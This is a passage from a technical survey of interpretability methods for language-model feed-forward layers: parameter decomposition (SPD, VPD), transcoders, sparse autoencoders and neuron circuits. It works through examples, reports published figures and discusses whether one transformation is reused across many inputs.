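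APD was unlikely to scale because a hundred components take as much memory as a hundred copies of the network. Researchers also had to choose the number of active components in advance, and gradients are often poor predictors of the effect of removing a component.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems. Their method, SPD, uses rank-one subcomponents of single matrices, which are cheap to store. Small networks that train alongside the subcomponents assign each one a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each input. An importance of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent, and 0 means that its presence makes no difference. To check these values, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

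$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays whole, and one with importance 0 can end up anywhere between absent and intact. The model runs with $W'$ in place of $W$, and training reduces both the difference from the original output and the importances. In the five-feature network, SPD's subcomponents had 99% of their proper length.

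### A mask worked by hand

The three feature vectors from the discussion of the SVD lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, with $f_1=(1,0)$. The identity matrix equals $\tfrac23(f_1f_1^\top+f_2f_2^\top+f_3f_3^\top)$, which has one subcomponent for each feature. On the input $f_1$, the three subcomponents output $\tfrac23 f_1$, $-\tfrac13 f_2$ and $-\tfrac13 f_3$, which add up to $f_1$.

Suppose the importances at this input are 1, 0.4 and 0, and every $r_c$ comes out at 0.5. The second mask is $0.4+0.6\times0.5=0.7$.

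| | Importance | Mask with every $r_c=0.5$ | Most damaging mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcomponent 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subcomponent 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Subcomponent 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Output (correct value (1, 0)) | | (0.87, −0.06) | (0.83, −0.29) |
| Distance from the correct output | | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The most damaging mask keeps the second subcomponent intact and removes the third. Removing as much as possible of both does slightly less damage (0.29) because their outputs partly cancel. This is why the rule covers every combination, not only removing everything unimportant at once.

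If later layers depend on the whole output, training can fix the error by raising all three importances to 1, which uses three subcomponents at every input. Two subcomponents that read and write along the two axes give the same matrix and use at most two at any input. The importance penalty therefore favours the shared description here, whereas the sparsity penalty of a transcoder or MOLT can favour the table.

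Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey ran a version of this test. They inserted an identity matrix into the middle of the five-feature network, and SPD split the matrix into two subcomponents, even though five features pass through it. APD failed on this network. For the layer with 50 neurons, SPD found 100 subcomponents in $W_{\text{in}}$, one per function, and 50 in $W_{\text{out}}$ that were active together for every function. Those 50 therefore act as one full-rank transformation that writes the results of all the functions. APD had divided $W_{\text{out}}$ into 100 components, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute to a poor choice for the number of active components.

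SPD could fail in a similar way when the importance penalty was too high, splitting the shared output matrix into roughly one subcomponent per function. The 2026 paper by Bushnaq and colleagues attributes this largely to a software choice that let masks fall slightly below zero.

### The five loss terms of VPD

Random masks rarely produce the worst combination, and with thousands of subcomponents the average error can be far smaller than the worst error. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds an adversary, a second optimiser that adjusts the $r_c$ to make the output as wrong as possible. VPD's loss has five terms.

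| Term | Weight | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | 0.5 | Change in the model's predictions under the adversary's masks |
| Stochastic reconstruction | 0.5 | Change in the predictions under random masks |
| Importance | 0.0002 | The total importance of all subcomponents |
| Frequency | 0.0001 | Subcomponents that are important at many positions |
| Remainder | 10 million | The mean squared entry of $\Delta$ |

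The reconstruction terms measure change with KL divergence. The adversary keeps its settings from one batch to the next and improves them three times per training step, which takes less compute than starting over for each batch. The remainder always has importance 0, so the masks can remove it too.

The importance and frequency terms combine into one formula. Write $N$ for the number of token positions in a batch and $s_c$ for the sum of $g_c^{\,p}$ over those positions. The two terms together are proportional to

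$$\frac1N\sum_c\Big[s_c+\tfrac12\,s_c\log_2(1+s_c)\Big].$$

The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At 0.4, the penalty for an importance of 0.1 is 40% of the penalty for an importance of 1, so even small importances add substantially to the penalty in the final stage.

Each of SPD's importance networks took only one subcomponent's activation as input. VPD instead uses a single transformer that takes the activations entering every weight matrix, at all positions in the text, and outputs all the importances. Based on its published dimensions, this transformer has roughly 540 million weights, about 19 times as many as the weights it helps to decompose. It controls only which subcomponents to protect, but that still gives it a lot of freedom. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that if training used the importances directly as masks, near-perfect reconstruction would be easy and would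 reveal little about how the model works.

### How many subcomponents a small language model uses

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they trained on a subset of the Pile, a large public text collection. Each layer has 768 stream dimensions and 3,072 neurons. They decomposed the 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, but not the embeddings. They also traced circuits between subcomponents and edited one by hand.

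The method had 38,912 subcomponents available. By the end of training, 9,972 were "alive", meaning their mean causal importance exceeded one in a million. On average, each position used 205 of them.

| Layer | Available | Alive | Alive, relative to total rank | Used per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 80% | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18% | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 42% | 49.5 |
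| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 75% | 92.0 |
| All | 38,912 | 9,972 | 54% | 205.0 |

Each layer has four attention matrices and two feed-forward matrices, and none can have a rank above 768. The total rank is therefore at most $24\times768=18{,}432$, and the number of alive subcomponents is 54% of that. A sum of rank-one matrices can't have a higher rank than the number of its terms, so if the weight matrices have full rank, the alive subcomponents can't reproduce them exactly. The rest of the weights must be in $\Delta$ and in subcomponents that are almost never important. VPD implies that the model can do without these.

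The 9,972 alive subcomponents don't necessarily hold fewer numbers than the original matrices, which hold 28 million. Each attention subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers and each feed-forward subcomponent takes 3,840, so the total is between 15 and 38 million, depending on the mix. The reduction is clear at each position, where the model needs about 2% of the alive subcomponents.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't give a separate total for the feed-forward layers, but their figures allow an estimate for the second layer. Its four attention matrices have 15, 48, 226 and 97 alive subcomponents, or 386 in total. These counts use the same definition of "alive" as the table, so subtracting them from the layer's total leaves $848-386=462$ for its two feed-forward matrices. That is 30% of the two matrices' combined rank, and far fewer than the layer's 3,072 neurons.

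Even if all 462 belonged to $W_{\text{out}}$, the necessary part of this layer's output would span at most 60% of the stream's dimensions. This seems to conflict with the finding in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that models need nearly all the dimensions of feed-forward outputs. However, the two results come from different models, and VPD tolerates larger errors than that measurement did. The second layer has by far the fewest alive subcomponents, so it is not representative of the other three.

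The average alive subcomponent is important at one position in 49, or about 20,000 times in a million tokens. The frequency varies widely: two attention subcomponents that together direct attention to the preceding tokens are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, while another responds only to the word "it". Frequent use is compatible with reuse, but it doesn't show that the inputs have little in common.

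### More capacity, same count

The test most relevant to reuse is whether the number of alive subcomponents depends on the number available. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. This time they counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens, which gives lower numbers than the other definition. All four runs, including the original, had between 6,500 and 7,000 alive subcomponents, with about the same sparsity and accuracy. Transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 features, trained on the same model, used nearly all their features.

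They then checked whether the larger transcoders had learned new features or split old ones. They counted two features as a match if their writing vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5. Of the features in the smaller transcoders, 57.0% had more than one match in the larger ones, which suggests splitting. Between VPD's smallest and largest runs, the figure was 2.7%.

The second comparison is weaker than it looks, because VPD's subcomponents often have no close match in another run. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds, the average cosine between a writing vector and its closest counterpart in another run was 0.48, up from 0.13 at the start of training. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output, reached 0.81. If a typical subcomponent has no match above 0.5, few will have two, even if the larger run has split some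 of them.

Some disagreement between runs is harmless, because any two perpendicular subcomponents describe a two-dimensional identity matrix equally well. Different seeds could choose different pairs and still agree on the transformation. This would not explain all of the disagreement, since grouping subcomponents into larger components raised the similarity, measured on whole matrices, only from 0.28 to 0.32. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. The number of subcomponents, which is stable across runs, is therefore better evidence than the particular subcomponents found. Bushnaq and colleagues don't report decomposing a model with random weights, so it is unclear how much of the plateau depends on training.

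### What the decomposition loses

The 205 subcomponents per position reproduce the model only roughly. The table gives the prediction loss (the average negative log-probability of the true next token) and the share of the original training run the model needed to reach that loss.

| What runs | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82% |
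| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the important subcomponents switched on, the model gives the true next token about 20% less probability (as a geometric average) and performs about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a corresponding figure of 10% for GPT-4 with a single layer replaced by a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. Part of what the model learned in the other 88% of training may depend on subcomponents that VPD marks as unimportant.

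Strong adversaries do much more damage. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues started a fresh adversary on a batch of 128 sequences. The KL divergence from the original model reached 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, setting all the weight matrices to zero produces a divergence of about 67, according to Goodfire's web version of the paper. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore greatly change the model's output.

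Bushnaq and colleagues argue against requiring perfect robustness. In a model with superposition, inactive circuits add small errors that mostly cancel. An adversary could make the total error large by removing only the circuits with negative errors, even if the decomposition were correct. To limit this, their test makes the adversary use the same setting for a subcomponent across all 128 sequences, so it has to find faults common to many inputs. This makes the collapse harder to dismiss as noise, although an adversary with tens of thousands of settings may still fit quirks of one batch. How much robustness a decomposition needs is an open question, and they suggest testing the removals that a researcher would plausibly make.

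VPD holds up better than transcoders when errors from earlier layers reach later ones. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the model's final predictions, as VPD does, with each transcoder receiving the original model's activations. With 32 active features per layer, these transcoders raised the prediction loss by 0.18. When each transcoder instead received activations containing the errors of earlier ones, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in both settings. This supports the idea that VPD's subcomponents reflect the model's own computation more closely than the transcoders' features do.

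All these language-model results come from one small model with an ungated feed-forward layer. That model has about a thousandth as many parameters as a 70-billion-parameter model, and larger models would probably need a larger importance network.

### The frequency penalty

The number of subcomponents VPD finds also depends on how strongly training discourages frequent use. Under the formula above, a subcomponent that is important at 16,384 positions in a batch, half the total, has a penalty of 131,000. If two subcomponents share the same work, each important at a different 8,192 of those positions, their combined penalty is 123,000, which is 6% lower. The importance term alone would be the same in both cases.

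The frequency penalty exists because one rank-one matrix can do several unrelated jobs. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw subcomponents with two roles, depending on whether the activation was positive or negative. They also describe a theoretical network with 64 circuits in which each group of eight adds up to a single rank-one matrix. Eight subcomponents would satisfy the importance penalty, and only the frequency penalty favors finding all 64.

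The same pressure can also split a transformation that the layer does reuse. For example, a subcomponent might read along $v_{\text{dog}}+v_{\text{cat}}$ and write a vector $u$ that stands for "animal". It equals $u\,v_{\text{dog}}^\top+u\,v_{\text{cat}}^\top$. If texts about dogs produce no component along $v_{\text{cat}}$, and vice versa, each half can be removed when the other is in use, so splitting lowers the penalty. The decomposition then lists two subcomponents that write the same vector, although the layer does one thing for both animals. A researcher looking for reuse should therefore check for subcomponents with nearly identical writing vectors. The capacity test varied the number of available subcomponents but not the weight of this penalty, so a different weight might move the plateau.

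A reader of the post that announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suspected that VPD relies on each subcomponent mattering for only a few tokens, whereas the circuits most worth understanding may be useful on many. One of the paper's authors answered that VPD can find subcomponents in nearly constant use, such as the pair that attends to preceding tokens, but conceded that it would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer that are all active at every position. If a feed-forward layer applied a few general transformations to every token, VPD might find their combined span without separating them.

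### Grouping subcomponents into components

A transformation of rank 50 appears as 50 subcomponents, so counting subcomponents overstates the number of transformations until something groups them. Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents that tend to be important at the same positions. Their algorithm looks for the grouping with the lowest total description length,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\,\big(\log_2 k+\alpha\,r_i\big),$$

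where $k$ is the number of groups, $r_i$ the number of subcomponents in group $i$, and $s_i$ the number of positions at which any of them is important. The first term is the number of bits needed to name a group each time it is in use. The second stands for the amount of machinery a person must examine at that position. Each subcomponent starts in its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly merges a pair, choosing at random among the cheapest merges. It continues until one group remains, then goes back to the point where merging stopped reducing the total.

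The result depends on $\alpha$. For two equally common subcomponents, merging pays if

$$\alpha<\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2},$$

where $q$ is the probability that one is important given that the other is. With 10,000 groups and $\alpha=1$, they merge if they coincide more than 13% of the time, and with $\alpha=10$ they must coincide more than 60% of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ carefully, and they rarely used the groups because most subcomponents were already interpretable. The algorithm also looks only at importance at the same position, so it can't join parts of a circuit that act on different tokens.

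Within a feed-forward layer, grouping has to combine subcomponents of $W_{\text{in}}$ with subcomponents of $W_{\text{out}}$. A subcomponent of $W_{\text{in}}$ turns a direction in the residual stream into a pattern over neurons, and a subcomponent of $W_{\text{out}}$ turns such a pattern back into a direction, so neither is a complete transformation by itself. The nonlinearity between them can also make the effect of one $W_{\text{in}}$ subcomponent depend on which others are active. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly measured how often pairs of $W_{\text{in}}$ subcomponents strongly drive the same neurons at the same positions. Many of the strong interactions were within a single group or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost all the others. If this holds up, researchers could study most groups separately, but the measure ignores whether an interaction affects the model's output.

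## Checking the parts against neurons and known answers

Transcoders, MOLTs and parameter decomposition all return a list of parts, whether or not the layer has any such parts. Korznikov and colleagues found on synthetic data that an SAE can reconstruct its input fairly well and still miss nearly all the true features. Different training runs also give different lists. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. On a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. If all the features belonged to the model, the overlap should be much larger.

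Researchers can check the parts by comparing them with the layer's own neurons, which certainly exist, or by running the method on a model whose true computation they know.

### How far neurons go

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how many neurons a language model needs to make a verb agree with its subject. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The parents", paired with altered versions such as "The parent". The measure $m$ is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. A circuit is a set of neurons at particular token positions. To test one, they fixed every neuron outside it at its average value over the dataset and computed

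$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit only})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{nothing})},$$

where "nothing" means that all neurons sit at their averages. Completeness is the same fraction with the circuit fixed at its averages and everything else running. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their contribution to $m$, which they calculated by multiplying the change in a neuron's activation between the paired prompts by the derivative of $m$ with respect to that activation. They took this derivative after freezing the same parts of the model as Golden did for the detached Jacobian, except that within each gate they froze only the sigmoid and let the gate's linear function of the input vary. A gated neuron is then a product of two linear functions of the input, so doubling the input quadruples its output,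 and multiplying its derivative by its input gives twice its actual output. They halved the derivative to correct for this.

About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers) were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. SAE features gave circuits of similar size. Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse because they used the coordinates of the layer's output vector, which needed circuits about 100 times larger. Nothing in the architecture ties meaning to those coordinates, whereas the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

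As in the test by Ahmad and colleagues, each circuit contains only what distinguishes one prompt from another in one narrow task, so even a layer that works like a lookup table could produce a small circuit. A result from Arora and colleagues comes closer to showing reuse. They asked 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and varied the strength of a single neuron in layer 23. For most of the questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron therefore has a similar effect for many states, though only within one kind of question.

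### Pruned neurons against transcoders

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons and transcoders as substitutes for the feed-forward layers of Gemma 3 4B, which have 10,240 gated neurons each. They counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units, because the two respond to different inputs. When the gate value $g$ is large, the neuron's activation is close to $g\,u$, where $u$ is its other reading. If $g$ and $u$ are similar in magnitude, the activation changes fastest along the sum of the two reading vectors when $u$ is positive and along their difference when $u$ is negative.

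At each token, they kept only the few dozen neurons with the largest activations and set the rest to zero. The pruned layer was a poor substitute by itself, so they multiplied its output by a trained matrix, initialized to the identity, and added a trained constant. The matrix applies the same linear adjustment to every neuron's writing vector. It has 6.6 million entries, compared with 1.3 billion weights in a transcoder with 262,144 features.

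They scored the substitutes in two ways. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the layer's output $y$ with the substitute's output $\hat y$, and the KL divergence compares the whole model's next-token probabilities before ($p$) and after ($q$) the substitution:

$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb E\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\lVert y-\bar y\rVert^2},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\sum_t p_t\log\frac{p_t}{q_t}.$$

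Here $\bar y$ is the average output, so an FVU of 1 means doing no better than always giving the average. The corrected neurons had lower KL divergence than the transcoders but substantially higher FVU, and the pattern held in other models.

The two measures can disagree because FVU weights every direction by its variance, while KL divergence reflects only what later layers use. Suppose a layer's output has variance 9 along one direction and 1 along a second, perpendicular direction, and later layers read only the second. A substitute that copies the first direction and replaces the second with its average has an FVU of 0.1, yet it removes all the information that later layers use from this layer. A substitute that does the opposite has an FVU of 0.9 and a KL divergence of zero.

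Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour. But their comparison favours neurons, because the correction was trained partly on KL, the measure on which neurons did better. The paper describes this correction only for neurons. Adding the same trained matrix to each transcoder would show how much of the neurons' advantage comes from the neurons themselves.

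### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Many transcoder features are near-copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its reading and writing vectors both have a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Such matches do not arise by chance, since a random direction in Gemma's 2,560 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.08 with the closest of 20,480 others.

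All 13 public transcoders examined contained neuron features. In one for a layer two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 8.9% of the dictionary but 63.8% of all activations. They were much less common in early layers.

Neuron features also accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's match with the layer's Jacobian. In layer 22, the cosine (defined earlier) between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's was about 0.3. It was the same with the neuron features alone and about 0.05 with the remaining features alone. This test favors neuron features because the layer's Jacobian is a sum of one rank-one piece per neuron.

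Whether the other features are real depends on how the transcoder was trained. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on layer 22 with different random seeds and counted the features whose reading and writing vectors both recurred across seeds with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The table shows results for dictionaries of 262,144 features. TopK transcoders keep a fixed number of features per token, and JumpReLU transcoders keep every feature above its own learned threshold.

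| Transcoder | Features that recur in another seed | Neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, main code | 21,000 | 14,000 |
| TopK, second codebase | 28,000 | 14,000 |
| JumpReLU, second codebase | 67,000 | 13,000 |

Most recurring features in the main TopK runs are neuron features, but the JumpReLU runs have at least 54,000 recurring features that are not. This weakens the paper's main claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge these features but don't explain them. The features could reflect combinations of neurons that the model uses, or regularities in the text that any such transcoder would pick up.

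Neurons are a good baseline but sometimes too coarse a unit, and transcoders capture some things that single neurons do not. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the transcoder feature and the neuron in the first six layers that best detected each phrase. The transcoder feature activated most strongly on text containing the phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. When shown the units' strongest activations, a language model could tell neurons apart about as well as transcoder features, but it did worse with neurons when the examples came from the whole range of activations.

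The addition circuit in Llama-3.1-8B gives a more direct comparison. Zeroing its 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from about 95% to 24%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream, of which 63 closely match neurons and 24 do not. Removing all 87 cut accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 left it at 75.2%, and removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski interpret the 24 as artefacts of training. That may be too strong, because removing the 24 along with the 63 lowered accuracy by a further 45 points. The two sets may partly compensate for each other, which removing one set at a time would not reveal.

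### A language model with known parts

Neurons are an imperfect standard because superposition may spread the layer's real units over many of them. *Sparse Transformer* offers a standard that doesn't depend on this question. It is a five-layer language model with 256 dimensions, trained on short children's stories. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons and computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big),$$

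where TopK keeps the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The output is therefore always a weighted sum of at most eight known writing vectors, and the weights give the reading vector of each neuron.

Every feed-forward layer outputs a sum of its neurons' writing vectors, so this formula alone does not make neurons the true units. The better reason to treat them as the true units is that each seems to have one job. On a description test like the one Heap and colleagues used, where guessing gives 50%, a sample of 100 neurons scored 86.6%. Neurons from a model with dense feed-forward layers and the same prediction loss scored 60.5%.

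Korznikov and colleagues, the group behind the SAE baselines, trained an SAE and a transcoder on the output of a middle layer. Both had 8,192 features with eight active at a time, which matches the layer exactly. For each true vector $v_i$, they took the highest cosine with any learned vector $r_j$ and averaged over all neurons:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\cos(v_i,r_j).$$

| | Transcoder | SAE |
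|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, as a share of the output's variance | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Match with the true writing vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| Match with the true reading vectors | 0.564 | not applicable |

The transcoder beat the SAE at every sparsity setting tested. A set of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24 on the matching measure, so both methods found real structure. An SAE is trained only on the layer's output, which many different sets of vectors can reconstruct. A transcoder must also learn which inputs trigger each vector, which narrows the possible sets.

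Even so, the transcoder left only 1% of the output unexplained, though its writing vectors were on average far from exact. It had the same form as the layer, so a perfect copy was possible. Shabalin and Piotrowski found something similar when they trained a new gated layer to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. With the same number of neurons, the new layer left 2.3% of the variance unexplained and reproduced 72.6% of the original neurons at a cosine above 0.7. With an eighth as many neurons, it left 15.2% unexplained and reproduced only 0.9%. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right parts.

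*Sparse Transformer* also shows how the neuron check can fail. A dense layer with 1,024 neurons, one-eighth as many as the model's middle layer, was trained to imitate that layer, with an error of 7.8%. Each dense neuron's activity drew mainly on about 150 of the original neurons. One dense neuron combined neurons for body parts, for verbs after "they" and for expressions of time. The dense neurons' weights were also roughly weighted averages of the original neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.15 when the pairing was shuffled.

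A method that perfectly recovered the original 8,192 units would find almost no matches among this dense layer's neurons, so a researcher who accepted only parts that match neurons would reject the correct answer. Training transcoders on the dense layer and comparing their features with the original units would test whether transcoders can undo the compression. This test would be closer to the situation in a real model.

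### Groups of neurons as one transformation

If neurons are good units, showing reuse means showing that several neurons act together as one larger transformation. Finding neurons that are active on many inputs isn't enough, because each neuron already applies its own rank-one matrix whenever it fires. For a group $G$, let $J_G(x)$ be the sum of its neurons' terms in the layer's Jacobian at input $x$. The group applies a single transformation if $J_G(x)$ is close to a fixed matrix times a number that varies with the input, which requires the neurons' terms to keep roughly the same proportions whenever the group is active. The participation ratio of the stacked matrices $J_G(x)$ measures this and equals 1 for a single transformation.

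The natural baseline shuffles each neuron's coefficients across inputs, separately for each neuron. This preserves how often and how strongly each neuron fires but destroys any coordination between neurons. Suppose a group has two neurons with perpendicular rank-one matrices of equal size, and their coefficients on three inputs are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The participation ratio is 1. Shuffling the second neuron's coefficients gives (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1), and the ratio rises only to 1.24. A ratio near 1 may therefore be weak evidence of coordination unless it is compared with the baseline. Researchers should also choose the group on one set of inputs and test it on another, because choosing neurons that vary together guarantees coordination on the first set.

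The 28 addition neurons would probably fail this strict test, because different ones fire for different sums. A looser test would check whether the group uses the same few maps in different tasks. It would find the leading singular directions of the stacked matrices on plain addition, then measure how much of the group's maps those directions capture on questions about months. The baseline would be other groups of 28 neurons, matched for how often they fire and how strongly they write.

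For each of four tasks, Feucht and colleagues located a small subspace of the residual stream that carries the answer, then kept the neurons whose writing vectors had more than 0.4 of their length inside it. A random vector would have about 0.06 of its length inside the 16-dimensional subspace for addition. They kept 28 neurons for addition, 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of the neurons for the other tasks were among the 28, whereas random sets of 28 and 16 neurons would almost never share one. Because the selection uses only writing vectors, this overlap directly shows only that the tasks share an output subspace.

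Ablation gives causal evidence that the 28 neurons matter for addition. Zeroing them lowered accuracy from 95% to 24%, whereas zeroing every other neuron in the layer, more than 14,000 of them, lowered it only to 86%. But the group could count as one addition mechanism or as six smaller ones, because its neurons fall into clusters that track the sum's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and the clusters write in perpendicular directions. Zeroing only the two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers.

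## Testing whether one transformation serves many inputs

To test whether a transformation is reused, a researcher finds a candidate on one set of inputs, A, then applies or removes it on a set B with different content and measures the change in a score such as accuracy. The second set is necessary because zeroing a group of neurons on the inputs used to choose it shows only that the model relies on the group for those inputs. The researcher then repeats the procedure with random transformations for comparison. These should match the candidate in size, rank and layer, and write in directions that the layer's real outputs use, because a vector in a direction the model's activations never take may not affect its output.

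Write $E_B(T)$ for the effect of transformation $T$ on set B, $T_A$ and $T_B$ for the candidates found on the two sets, and $\bar E_B(R)$ for the average effect of the random ones. Then

$$\text{transfer}=\frac{E_B(T_A)-\bar E_B(R)}{E_B(T_B)-\bar E_B(R)}$$

is 1 if the imported candidate works as well as a native one, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

Transfer between tasks is often partial. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) compares directions learned on questions about colours with directions learned on questions about materials. The controls are random combinations of the model's own activations, perpendicular to the learned direction and normalised at each layer. On the colour task, the material directions beat the strongest control by 0.199 (interval 0.119 to 0.271). On the materials task, the colour directions beat it by only 0.043, and the interval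 reached zero. On both tasks, directions learned on the task itself had much larger effects.

### Country to capital

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gives a well-known example of a feed-forward update that works outside its original context. Merullo and colleagues asked GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland and checked after each layer which token the residual stream would predict if the model stopped there. The top token was "Poland" up to layer 18, and the feed-forward layer in layer 19 changed it to "Warsaw".

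They saved that layer's output vector $u$ and moved it to the prompt "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which has nothing to do with capitals. The model would normally continue with "China", but when $u$ replaced the outputs of the last six feed-forward layers, it predicted "Beijing".

In Merullo and colleagues' dataset of 248 countries and territories, the vector for capital cities raised the typical rank of the right capital from about 10th to 3rd and made it the top prediction 21.3% of the time. The vector had no real effect in about 37% of cases, which they attribute to weak associations for rarely mentioned countries. A vector for capitalising a word succeeded 53.5% of the time, and one for the past tense 7.8%.

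A little algebra shows what this vector can and cannot do. Ignoring the final normalisation, the model's score for a token $t$ is the dot product of that token's output vector $e_t$ with the stream:

$$e_t\cdot(x+u)=e_t\cdot x+e_t\cdot u .$$

The last term is the same for every country, so adding $u$ can raise city names above country names, but it cannot favour Beijing over Warsaw. That preference must already be in $x$. The model reuses the step "give the capital and not the country", while the pairing of countries with capitals comes from earlier layers or the token vectors.

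The same reasoning may explain why the mechanism seems confined to one-to-one relations. Argentina and Mexico share an official language, but adding the same vector to both countries' representations leaves them exactly as far apart as before, whereas a linear map could bring them together. Merullo and colleagues found no sign of the mechanism when they asked models for languages or nationalities.

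A lookup table can also hold a fixed vector. One entry, with a key that detects a request for a capital and the value $u$, would serve every country. Jacobians would largely miss this reuse, because a vector that is the same for every country does not affect how the layer's output changes with the country.

The control in this experiment was the unmodified model, which is weaker than a random vector of the same length substituted in the same six layers. Replacing those layers' outputs also removes whatever they usually add, and the right capital already ranked about 10th, so anything that lowered the rank of "China" might have moved the capital up. A random vector would measure that effect. It would be surprising if one put the right city first a fifth of the time, but the published results don't show how often it would. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, capitalisation worked about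 as well, and the other two tasks gave weaker results.

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) reports that arithmetic on capital cities works better inside a subspace taken from certain attention heads than on the raw hidden states. In that subspace, it is as accurate as the model itself after five worked examples. This supports the idea that the stream already contains the relation between countries and capitals before any feed-forward layer adds $u$.

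### Removing units and testing on unseen facts

In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for reuse by disabling feed-forward units in Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They gave the models prompts about 12 relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive. For each relation, they ranked units by how well a unit's average activity separated prompts about that relation from prompts about others. They then zeroed the top 3,000 units and asked 50 new questions about the same relation, with no subjects in common with the earlier prompts.

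Accuracy fell notably for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random units made little difference on average over ten draws. Accuracy reached zero for only one relation in one of the models, so most facts do not depend entirely on these units. Some units served several relations. The sets for a person's occupation and an athlete's position shared 297 units, whereas two random sets of 3,000 from the smaller model's 835,584 units would share about 11.

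This is direct evidence that some feed-forward units matter for many facts with different subjects, but it doesn't show what those units do. The prompts name the relation ("The CEO of NVIDIA is?"), so a unit that only detects the word "CEO" would pass the test. The random units also came from the whole model, while the chosen ones cluster in the middle layers. About one in six of the 835,584 units is a coordinate of a layer's output vector, not a neuron.

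### Linear maps across many layers

Other evidence for reuse concerns whole stretches of the network. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one linear map can take a model from a subject to its answer. Let $s$ be the vector at the last token of a subject, such as "Miles Davis", at a middle layer. For a prompt like "Miles Davis plays the", they computed the Jacobian of the final-layer vector, from which the model predicts "trumpet", with respect to $s$. They averaged the Jacobians of eight examples into a matrix $W$ and predicted the answers for new subjects with

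$$\mathrm{LRE}(s)=\beta Ws+b .$$

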